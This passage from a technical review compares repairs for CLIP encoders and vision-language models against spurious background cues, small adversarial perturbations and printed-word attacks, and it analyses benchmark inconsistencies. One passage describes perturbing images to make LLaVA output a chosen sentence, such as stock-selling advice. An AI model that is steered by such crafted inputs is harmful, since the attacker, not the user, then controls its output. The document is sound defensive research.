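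On Waterbirds, even the looser rule leaves almost two thirds of the worst group misclassified. (The paper's summary table pairs the strict result of 24.6% with an overall accuracy of 72.0%, but the autoencoder that reached 24.6% had an overall accuracy of 69.0%. The 72.0% came from a different one.) Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue like a background mixes with other features as it passes through the network, so it is easiest to isolate early on. The selection rule may be another reason. As published, it picks latents that respond more to water than to land, but the worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land, and deleting water latents can do little for pictures without water.

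A different decomposition had more success with a CLIP model of the same size. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the final image vectors of ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts and identifies the background ones by comparing them with text descriptions. Removing the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 concepts left average accuracy about the same. The background is still separable at the end of the network, so mixing in late layers can't fully explain the poor results with latents. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures, removing background concepts raised accuracy only from 6.2% to 18.8%.

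### Editing neurons by their descriptions

Researchers had tried the same idea on ordinary image classifiers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of each neuron based on the image regions that activate it most. To test whether the descriptions help with repairs, the researchers built a dataset with a spurious cue. Half the training pictures in each of ten classes had the correct class name written in the corner, while every test picture had a random class name there. A ResNet18 trained on these pictures scored 58.8% on the test, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text.

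MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined included "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these 300 by how much the model's validation accuracy depended on each, then deleted them one by one, starting with the least important. Accuracy on the test rose by 4.9 points after 13 deletions. Ranking and deleting from all the neurons in the same way gained less than one point, so the descriptions did help. But the researchers used the attacked pictures to decide when to stop. When they chose the stopping point without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. Either way, the repair recovered less than half of the 11 points lost, even though the cue was simple and the researchers knew exactly what it was.

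*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* tests the method on a medical problem. A VGG-16 classifier for skin lesions had neurons for red skin, rulers and plasters, none of which should affect a diagnosis. The researchers deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean pictures improved slightly, but the model stayed highly sensitive to the cues. When they tinted the pictures red, accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. The model became much less sensitive only after they retrained it with rulers, plasters and red tints added to random pictures.

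That fall is surprising because the red-skin neurons counted in favour of "not melanoma", so a red tint should have made the model choose that answer more often. An artificial tint may activate different neurons than naturally red skin does. If so, the labelled neurons were the wrong ones to delete for this test.

### Projection and group labels on the same models

An engineer can also remove a cue without opening the image encoder. If a is a direction of length 1 that stands for the cue, such as the difference between the text vectors for "water background" and "land background", then text-side projection replaces each class vector t by

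t′ = t − (t · a)a

The similarity of an image vector x to the new class vector is x · t − (t · a)(x · a), which no longer depends on how much of the cue x contains. Projecting the cue out of x instead gives the same similarity. Methods that edit text vectors and methods that edit image vectors therefore differ mainly in how they choose a and rescale the results. *PRISM* (2025), for example, uses a language model to list likely cues, then learns a projection that suppresses them.

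Other repairs rely on group labels, which give both the class and the cue for each picture. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues presented together with Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. After each training step it updates the weight q of every group g:

new q(g) ∝ q(g) × exp(η × loss of g)

Here η controls how fast the weights change. If waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0, the other groups have 0.2, and η is 0.5, the weight of the first group grows by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, relative to the others. Last-layer retraining keeps the encoder fixed and refits the final classifier on a set with the same number of pictures from each group. The classifier learns which directions to ignore without anyone identifying them, but it works only for the classes in the training set.

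Yeo and colleagues compared several repairs on the same three OpenCLIP models. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Repair | Information about the cue | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads ablated (TextSpan) | A person's labels for the heads | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Text-side projection | Names of the backgrounds | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
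| Image-side projection | A language model's suggestions | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| LTC | Group labels for validation pictures | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC | CLIP's own guesses of the groups | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary trained classifier | None in training | 35.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation pictures | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | Group labels for validation pictures | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
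| Just Train Twice with LTC | Group labels for validation pictures | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The methods in the last four rows train a small network on CLIP's image vectors. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. A contrastive adapter moves the vectors of pictures from the same class closer together.

Text-side projection, which needs only the names of the cues, beats ablating hand-labelled heads on two of the three models. On ViT-H/14, however, its average accuracy drops to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. LTC is more consistent, but it beats the next-best training-free repair by only 1 point on ViT-L/14, and it uses group labels, which the others don't use.

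Training without any correction can lower worst-group accuracy. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, according to the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Training a classifier on these pictures lowered ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 35.2%. With a correction, training beats every training-free repair on the two larger models. Adding LTC to Just Train Twice gave another 3 to 14 points, so LTC's head edits remove something that the training leaves in place.

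The comparison excludes group DRO and last-layer retraining, whose results usually come from a ResNet-50. For example, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 92.5% for group DRO with artificially varied backgrounds and an extra stage of pretraining. That figure isn't comparable to the CLIP figures because the encoder, its training data and the images all differ.

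### Why Waterbirds results are hard to compare

Even the unmodified models score differently from paper to paper. For OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, Gandelsman and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 37.2%, while Yeo and colleagues report 50.3%, a gap larger than many published gains. Joseph and colleagues report a baseline of 22.4% for ViT-B/32. The gain from ablating location heads in ViT-L/14 was 25 points in the original paper but 17 in the later comparison, perhaps because different people labelled the heads.

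Prompt wording could explain some of these gaps. If a change in wording makes a model slightly more likely to answer "landbird", accuracy rises for landbirds on water and falls for waterbirds on land, and the worst group may change. In Gandelsman and colleagues' results, the worst group is landbirds on water for the two smaller models but waterbirds on land for ViT-H/14. Such a shift can raise worst-group accuracy without making the model less dependent on the background. Researchers could rule this out by adjusting the balance between the two answers before measuring the baseline.

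Worst-group accuracy also varies among trained classifiers. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which refits only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and other models, reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for ordinary training. Its results also differ greatly from published values for the same methods, partly because its features come from a deliberately simple training setup. A gain is therefore most trustworthy when the same researchers measured both the baseline and the improved accuracy on the same model.

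### Finding cues that nobody named in advance

All the repairs above, except those in the medical classifier, deal with cues that the dataset's makers built in or annotated. Even *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, which looks for biases without group labels, tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits. Finding a known cue without group labels is a useful check, but an engineer inspecting a new model doesn't know what to look for or when to stop.

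*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* provides the best example of a real discovery, which concerns ImageNet's class "ox". The researchers compared the neurons that a ResNet50 uses for this class with a list of expected concepts, then inspected by hand the neurons that matched nothing on the list. These responded to palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. Many of ImageNet's photos of oxen evidently show them pulling carts or ploughs in India, and the network had learned the surroundings along with the animal.

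To confirm this, the researchers generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox. A single cue had little effect, and real photographs of oxen outscored pictures with only one cue more than 98% of the time. When a picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers for over half of the pictures. The neurons therefore led to a correct prediction about new images, but only for a combination of cues. The researchers did not remove these neurons and repeat the test.

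*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searched more broadly for spurious cues in ImageNet classifiers. It examined the main directions of variation in a network's activations for each class instead of single neurons. It found cues such as eucalyptus leaves for koalas, twigs for the indigo bunting (a bird), and forest for mountain bikes. It also published a test set of pictures that show such a cue without the object, for 100 classes. An earlier search based on single neurons had reported no spurious cue for 46 of these classes.

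The closest case for CLIP itself is the red background in skin pictures, which Dreyer and colleagues addressed by retraining the classifier rather than deleting latents. Asking a language model for likely cues takes less work than searching through features, but it works only for cues people already suspect. Yeo and colleagues found that this method failed for gender, probably because the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a source of bias.

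Some repairs don't require identifying the spurious cue. *SegDebias* (2025) isolates the object with a segmentation model and suppresses the rest of the picture, so nobody has to know which part of the background is misleading. This can't help when the cue belongs to the object, as hair does to a face. *SAGE* (2025) instead selects among prompts and needs no extra training data. Engineers can use both methods on a model whose internal features nobody has interpreted, but neither method produces a list of cues to check in the next model.

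## Repairing the model by further training

Engineers have to find a head or latent before they can switch it off or subtract it, but they can train the model further without knowing which features caused its errors. They show it pictures that fool it and adjust the weights until it answers correctly. To defend against small perturbations, they search for the most harmful change to every training picture. To defend against written words, they have so far used random words instead of searching for the most harmful one.

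### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss L on the training pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture within a budget ε:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made min-max optimisation the standard formulation of adversarial training. The inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the attacked picture.

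Here is one training update for an invented classifier that chooses between "cat" and "goose". It multiplies each of two measurements of the picture by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat". The attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2.

| | Shape | Fine texture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before the update | 1.00 | 3.00 | |
| Original picture of a cat | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
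| Worst picture within the budget | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weights after the update | 1.30 | 2.96 | |
| The same worst picture, new weights | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Both weights are positive, so the attacker does the most harm by lowering both measurements. With the loss log(1 + e^(−score)) and a step size of 1, the training step then adds 0.38 times each measurement to its weight. The weight for shape rises, and the weight for texture falls because the attack has made the texture measurement negative. Training on the original picture would have raised both weights.

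Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely less on cues that a small change can reverse. Fine texture is one such cue, but it was useful on ordinary pictures, so the model will get some of those pictures wrong.

### TeCoA and FARE

The first standard method for CLIP was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It trains the image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures with the loss

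L = −log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that CLIP's softmax gives to the sentence for the true class. Averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, TeCoA raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 points.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two weaknesses in this loss. It involves only the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the similarity to every other sentence. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the vector's length can drift, which matters to VLMs that use the vector without rescaling it. Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor text:

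L = maximum of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The loss pulls the vector φ gives the attacked picture towards the vector φ₀ gives the clean picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 with both methods, using L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation originally needed to train CLIP. Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets, in percent.

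| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 73.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 / 60.0 | 62.3 / 43.6 | 37.3 / 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 / 67.0 | 46.1 / 43.1 | 16.6 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 / 54.2 | 60.6 / 42.3 | 44.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 / 61.1 | 52.4 / 45.9 | 33.3 / 32.4 |

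TeCoA does better on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, but on other datasets it loses an average of 13 to 19 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 6 to 12. Some individual losses are much larger than these averages. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% to between 18% and 26% with all four repaired encoders.

FARE's small lead over TeCoA in the last column comes from a single dataset, PCAM, which contains tissue samples with two possible labels. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores about 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

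### Later ways to fine-tune CLIP

Most later methods keep the min-max problem and change how they keep the new encoder close to the original. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) introduces QT-AFT, which replaces class labels with detailed captions. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes the attack instead, generating it against richer descriptions so that it still works when the wording changes slightly. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on image-caption pairs from the web, as the original CLIP did.

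The strongest published fine-tuning results are from Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, a method they call TRAG. It starts from the change in an image vector,

Δr = new vector of the attacked picture − original vector of the clean picture

with both vectors scaled to length 1. FARE's approach penalises Δr equally in all directions. But the cat's lead over the goose changes only if Δr has a component along the difference between their text vectors, so some directions matter more than others.

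Other methods train the model to match the original model's answers, which protects such differences unevenly. The penalty for each pair of classes is proportional to the product of their original probabilities. If CLIP gives 95% to "cat" and 5% to "goose", the product is 0.0475. For two classes at 0.1% each, the product is one millionth, so training hardly protects the difference between them.

TRAG uses the text encoder to find the important directions. It calculates how the text vector of each ImageNet class name would move if the encoder's input changed slightly, and gives the most weight to the directions in which the vectors move most. The matrix M averages these weights over the class names, counting names more heavily if they fit the picture better. TRAG then adds the penalty ΔrᵀMΔr to TeCoA's loss.

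Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a budget of 2/255. The accuracies below are averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. "Shift" is the average squared distance between the original and new vectors of clean pictures. The last column gives the CIDEr score under attack for LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that uses CLIP's ViT-L/14. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people.

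| Method | Tie to the original model | Clean | Attacked | Shift | LLaVA captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 65.6% | 0.4% | 0 | not given |
| TeCoA | None | 49.2% | 26.3% | 0.44 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | Answers | 54.1% | 32.0% | 0.35 | 35.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | Attention | 52.6% | 29.3% | 0.66 | 42.1 |
| AGFT | Softened answers | 56.4% | 33.6% | 0.60 | 38.4 |
| FARE | Image vectors | 57.1% | 29.3% | 0.16 | 70.1 |
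| QT-AFT | Image vectors, with captions | 56.1% | 29.9% | 0.17 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | Image vectors, weighted by direction | 59.6% | 35.1% | 0.24 | 73.5 |

TRAG has the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, but part of its lead comes from ImageNet, whose labels it trains on. On the other 15 datasets, its clean accuracy is 1.7 points above FARE's and its accuracy under attack is 1.0 point above AGFT's. The weighting by direction also contributes less than the comparison with FARE suggests. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with an equal penalty in all directions and kept the same training set-up, the encoder still reached 58.7% clean accuracy and 34.4% accuracy under attack.

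The last two columns are more useful for choosing an encoder for a VLM. The three methods with a shift below 0.25 have caption scores of 70 or more, while the other four score between 36 and 42. AGFT has the second-best attacked accuracy, but its captions are no better than TeCoA's. LLaVA was trained to use the original encoder's output, so it probably has trouble using an encoder whose vectors have moved too far from the original ones, even if that encoder classifies robustly.

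Schlarmann and colleagues proved that shifting an image vector changes its similarity to any sentence by at most 2d/v, where d is the distance the vector moves and v is its length before or after the shift, whichever is longer. With FARE's average shift of 0.16, d is about 0.4 for vectors of length 1, so the theorem allows a change of 0.8. CLIP often chooses between labels whose similarities differ by a few hundredths, so the theorem is much too loose to explain why FARE preserves accuracy.

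Larger encoders do better. With TRAG, ViT-L/14 reaches 70.8% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under attack. On SigLIP, TRAG raised the share of COCO photographs matched to a correct caption from 0.5% to 37.9% under attack, but lowered it from 63.9% to 59.7% without an attack. Cui and colleagues used 20 steps for each attack in their classification tests, while Schlarmann and colleagues used 100, so an attack with more steps might reduce the classification accuracy somewhat further.

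### Adversarial training from the beginning

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on attacked pictures from the start instead of fine-tuning a finished one. At each training step, the attack alters pictures to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones. Training used more than five billion samples from a web dataset, first at low resolution with two PGD steps and finally at 336 × 336 pixels with four steps and a budget of 8/255. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs, while fine-tuning ViT-B/32 with TRAG took about four hours on two graphics cards.

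The table gives percent accuracy on clean pictures and under attack at 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE encoders are the ViT-L/14 versions trained at 4/255.

| Test set | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.9 → 42.5 | 70.8 → 35.4 | 74.8 → 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.5 | 19.8 → 3.0 | 23.7 → 2.6 | 46.1 → 21.6 |
| Car models | 79.4 | 37.8 → 8.5 | 63.8 → 12.7 | 91.7 → 88.0 |
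| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 78.4 → 29.7 | 76.3 → 27.2 | 95.1 → 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 22.5 → 6.5 | 18.2 → 11.1 | 37.8 → 5.0 |

ΔCLIP is far more robust on most of these sets and loses much less clean accuracy. But it is also a larger model (ViT-H) with higher resolution and different training data. An OpenCLIP model without adversarial training scores 89.6% on the car models, so the data probably explain most of ΔCLIP's high clean accuracy there. Comparing ΔCLIP with a ViT-H trained on the same data without attacks would show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. Cui and colleagues did not include ΔCLIP in their comparison.

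The advantage carries over to VLMs. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 4/255 while it captioned COCO photographs. The CIDEr score fell from 121.7 to 4.4 with the original CLIP and from 106.8 to 52.8 with FARE, but only from 120.1 to 100.1 with ΔCLIP. When they also trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked pictures, the score under attack rose to 104.4, while the clean score fell to 116.6.

This extra training helps only if the encoder is already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it made LLaVA unusable. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that it lowered clean and attacked performance with such an encoder. They got much better results by training LLaVA from the start with encoders already trained on attacked image-caption pairs, an approach used earlier in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025). Under strong attacks,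 caption scores were an average of 28 points higher, and accuracy on questions about pictures 11.7% higher, than with encoders such as FARE that must stay close to the original CLIP. Adversarial training of the whole model then added another 1.9 to the caption scores and 4.3 to the accuracy.

To predict which encoders would work, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's and tested zero-shot classification under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on image-caption pairs did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did poorly. This test takes much less compute than training a VLM for each candidate.

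### Interpretability of robust encoders

Adversarial training seems to make encoders easier to interpret, but the evidence is mostly about whole image vectors, not individual heads or latents. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) shows this for robust CLIP image encoders using feature inversion, which adjusts the pixels of an arbitrary starting picture until its vector matches a target vector. With a robust encoder, different starting pictures lead to different final pictures with the same recognisable content, sometimes mirrored. The target can also be the vector of a sentence, and the final picture then shows what the encoder associates with that sentence.

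Adversarial training limits how far small pixel changes can move the vector. To reach a distant target, the program has to draw something the encoder treats as real content, which people can usually recognise. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP text encoders are also easier to invert and interpret.

The only evidence about latents in this area comes from Gorton and Lewis, whose sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 models more accurately than those of ordinarily trained ones. Nobody appears to have trained the same autoencoder on an ordinary and a robust CLIP and checked whether people can describe more of the robust model's latents.

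Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they attacked their most robust version of LLaVA. They optimised small changes to images to make the model output a fixed sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, parts of that sentence seemed to appear as visible letters in the images, although the program was not instructed to write anything. Training had made the model resistant to faint noise, and writing in the image was evidently one of the remaining ways to change its output.

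### Why written words are a different problem

Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to written words. Black letters on a white label change some pixel values by nearly 255 steps, about 64 times the usual training limit of 4. The min-max problem covers only changes within that limit, so an encoder can solve it perfectly and still classify a cat with a "goose" label as a goose.

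The word is also real information about the picture, and the encoder learned to use it from captions that repeat visible text. FARE trains the encoder to keep using it. If a training photograph showed the cat with "goose" written on it, the target would be the original CLIP's vector, which has a similarity of 0.30 to the goose label. TeCoA uses the true label instead, but its training pictures contain no deliberately misleading words, so the training does little to discourage the encoder from reading text.

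Adversarial fine-tuning may still unintentionally weaken a model's ability to read text in images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, and on VQAv2, which asks about pictures in general. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy fell by about a quarter on TextVQA, from 37.1% to 27.6%, but only from 74.5% to 68.3% on VQAv2. With TeCoA, the relative losses were 44% on TextVQA and 15% on VQAv2. The details that an encoder learns to ignore during this training may include the fine strokes of small letters, while large letters on a sticky note would remain easy to read.

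ΔCLIP is unlikely to offer even this accidental protection, since LLaVA scores almost as well on TextVQA with ΔCLIP (45.1%) as with an ordinary CLIP at the same resolution (46.1%). No published test seems to measure how well TeCoA, FARE or ΔCLIP resists misleading words on objects. Wang and colleagues suggest adding pictures with misleading text to adversarial training but leave it for future work.

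### Training on pictures with added words

Training a model to resist written words usually relies on random examples instead of the worst-case search. Azuma and Matsui made their examples using a method from Ilharco and colleagues. A program picks a wrong class name, one of three fonts, one of eight colours and a size between 20 and 40 points, adds a thin outline in another colour, and prints the word at a random place in the picture.

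Training on random versions of the text teaches the model to do well on average, which is a weaker goal than doing well in the worst case. Suppose a trained model is right on 90% of pictures with such text. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 versions of the text on one photograph would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Attempts on the same photograph are related, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. To improve the worst case, researchers could generate several random versions at each step and train on the one the model handles worst.

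Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP's encoders alone and trained a matrix W that projects the 512-dimensional image and text vectors down to 256 dimensions. The training brings a picture with an added word close to the same picture without it, and separates it from the vector of the word. Another term in the loss,

γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

keeps the rows of W close to length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that W discards some directions without distorting the rest. Without this term, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures collapsed to 12.9%.

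The projection nearly eliminated CLIP's ability to match a picture to the word printed on it. Its accuracy at choosing the right word from about 20,000 English words fell from 62.6% to 0.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added words rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on the unaltered pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. After the projection, added words still lowered accuracy by about ten points, even though the model could hardly identify them. Some of this loss may come from letters covering the object.

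PAINT, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, changes the image encoder's weights. They first fine-tune the encoder on scene photographs with wrong class names printed on them. Then they mix the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.35, a weight that training moved from 0.40 to 0.60 ends up at 0.47. They choose α to give the best average accuracy on the new task and on an ordinary one such as ImageNet, which requires no retraining for each value. (*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies preference-based training to the same problem, prints the formula with α and 1 − α exchanged.)

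On the PAINT test set, the method raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The sticky notes in that set named classes that did not appear in the fine-tuning, so the model had learned something more general than ignoring particular words. Larger models were more vulnerable before the repair but easier to repair.

### Learning one token

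Defense-Prefix, the method of Azuma and Matsui, changes neither encoder. It learns the input vector of a single new token, written here as [DP], and puts it before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] cat". The loss is

L = L₀ + 3L₁

L₀ is low when the model picks the true class for a picture with a wrong word on it. L₁ is low when adding the token doesn't change the model's probabilities for a clean picture. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4% without L₁, but only to 60.9% with it.

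Changing the text can help even though the image vector still contains the written word. The ordinary class vector for "goose" is similar to pictures of both geese and the written word. The token probably shifts the class vectors so that the written word affects the classification less.

Azuma and Matsui compared the three methods on ViT-B/32, running PAINT themselves with α = 0.35. The first two columns are averages over ten datasets, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

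| Method | Clean | With printed words | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Learned projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

The learned projection lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, which makes it unsuitable for most uses. PAINT is best on printed words and weaker on real photographs, perhaps because changing the whole encoder lets it adapt to the look of the printed labels. A single token can adapt much less. PAINT's gain of 8 points on its own photographs is far below the 41 points reported for ViT-L/14. The smaller model, the different training pictures and the fixed α may all contribute.

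About a quarter of Defense-Prefix's gain may come from slightly changing the prompt rather than from learning to resist words. A token trained only to keep answers on clean pictures unchanged, without seeing any attacked picture, raised average accuracy on the three sets of real photographs from 46.8% to 51.2%. The full method raised it to 64.5%. Two of the three sets are small, so this estimate is uncertain.

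Because the image vectors stay the same, a company that has already encoded millions of pictures can add the token without encoding them again. It can also reuse the token in other systems built on CLIP's text encoder, such as RegionCLIP, which finds and names objects in pictures. On COCO pictures with misleading words, the token raised RegionCLIP's score on a standard detection measure from 25.0 to 41.0 when the object locations were given, but only from 11.0 to 14.4 when RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself.

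The token only works in systems that compare images with class names. *QuISE* (2026) points out that this excludes VLMs that give open-ended answers, and that PAINT requires access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. The learned projection doesn't work for a VLM like LLaVA either, because it changes CLIP's final image vector, while LLaVA uses the patch tokens. Of these three repairs for written words, only PAINT changes the encoder output that such a VLM uses.

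## Comparing the repairs under equal conditions

A published gain depends on the starting model, the pictures and the list of possible answers as well as on the repair. With Defense-Prefix, the learned token that goes before each class name, a ViT-B/32 scored 58% on RTA-100 in Azuma and Matsui's tests and 73% in tests by Joseph and colleagues. The undefended model also scored higher in the second set of tests (66% instead of 47%), so the higher figure doesn't mean that the token worked better. For a fair comparison, the same researchers need to run every repair on the same encoders. Liu and colleagues published the broadest comparison of this kind in November 2026.

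### Average results for five encoders

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five OpenCLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Liu and colleagues reran Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, which removes heads one at a time, and also reported the figures from the original Dyslexify paper. In the last two rows, the selected heads are turned off for every image.

| Repair | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
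|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | not given | 81.0 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Heads chosen by Text Attribution Score | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

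RTA-100 and ImageNet-100 with text are the largest attacked sets, so their figures are the most reliable. On both, the heads chosen by the Text Attribution Score beat Defense-Prefix by about seven points and the rerun of Dyslexify by about five. On PAINT, the four head-based rows differ by only one or two photographs.

The Disentangling column mixes two versions of the test. Its percentages fit 180 photographs for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, but 160 for the other rows. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 objects and 8 written words for this set, which make 160 combinations. The other 20 photographs probably show the objects without a misleading word. Results for the undefended models support this explanation. The same researchers had apparently tested these models on all 180 photographs in July, and each model got 19 or 20 more right than in November.

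If the repaired models also label those 20 easy photographs correctly, their accuracy on the attacked photographs alone would be about 64% for Defense-Prefix and 59% for the rerun of Dyslexify. The newer head selections would then lead by four or five points more than in the table. The PAINT column has a similar mismatch (103 and 110 photographs), but this has little effect because undefended accuracy is almost the same on both versions.

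Training a dictionary doesn't seem to improve the repair itself. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, heads chosen with random directions averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, 77.0% on ImageNet-100 with text and 81.0% on clean pictures. Using learned latents with the same score gave results within one percentage point of these.

### Why the Dyslexify figures differ

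The original Dyslexify averages are one to seven points higher than the rerun's. Hufe and colleagues searched for heads using the whole ImageNet-100 training set, while the July paper used only 0.1% of ImageNet's training pictures, or about 1,280. With so few pictures, a small gain from removing a head is hard to tell from noise, and a wrong decision affects every later step of the search.

The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. The same group's two reruns agree for three of the five models but not for ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14. ViT-g/14's accuracy on RTA-100 was 67.0% in July and 59.9% in November, and neither paper explains the change. For some models, the reruns also cast doubt on Hufe and colleagues' finding that a much smaller set of pictures is enough. ViT-H/14, for instance, scored 72.2% on Disentangling in the original paper and 53.9% in both reruns.

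With the original figures, the Text Attribution Score's average lead over Dyslexify on RTA-100 shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.3, and Dyslexify moves slightly ahead on PAINT. The Text Attribution Score still leads on RTA-100 by three to seven points in each of the three largest models.

### Where the older repairs do better

On ViT-L/14, unlike in the averages, older repairs score best on all four attacked sets. Dyslexify leads on RTA-100 (69.3%), PAINT (79.6%) and ImageNet-100 with text (75.0%), and Defense-Prefix leads on Disentangling (77.2%). The averages are therefore a poor guide to choosing a repair for this model.

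Hufe and colleagues also compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on a ViT-L. Dyslexify scored higher on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%), but Defense-Prefix scored higher on Disentangling (82.8% against 60.6%). The gap on Disentangling is 40 photographs out of 180, far too large to be chance.

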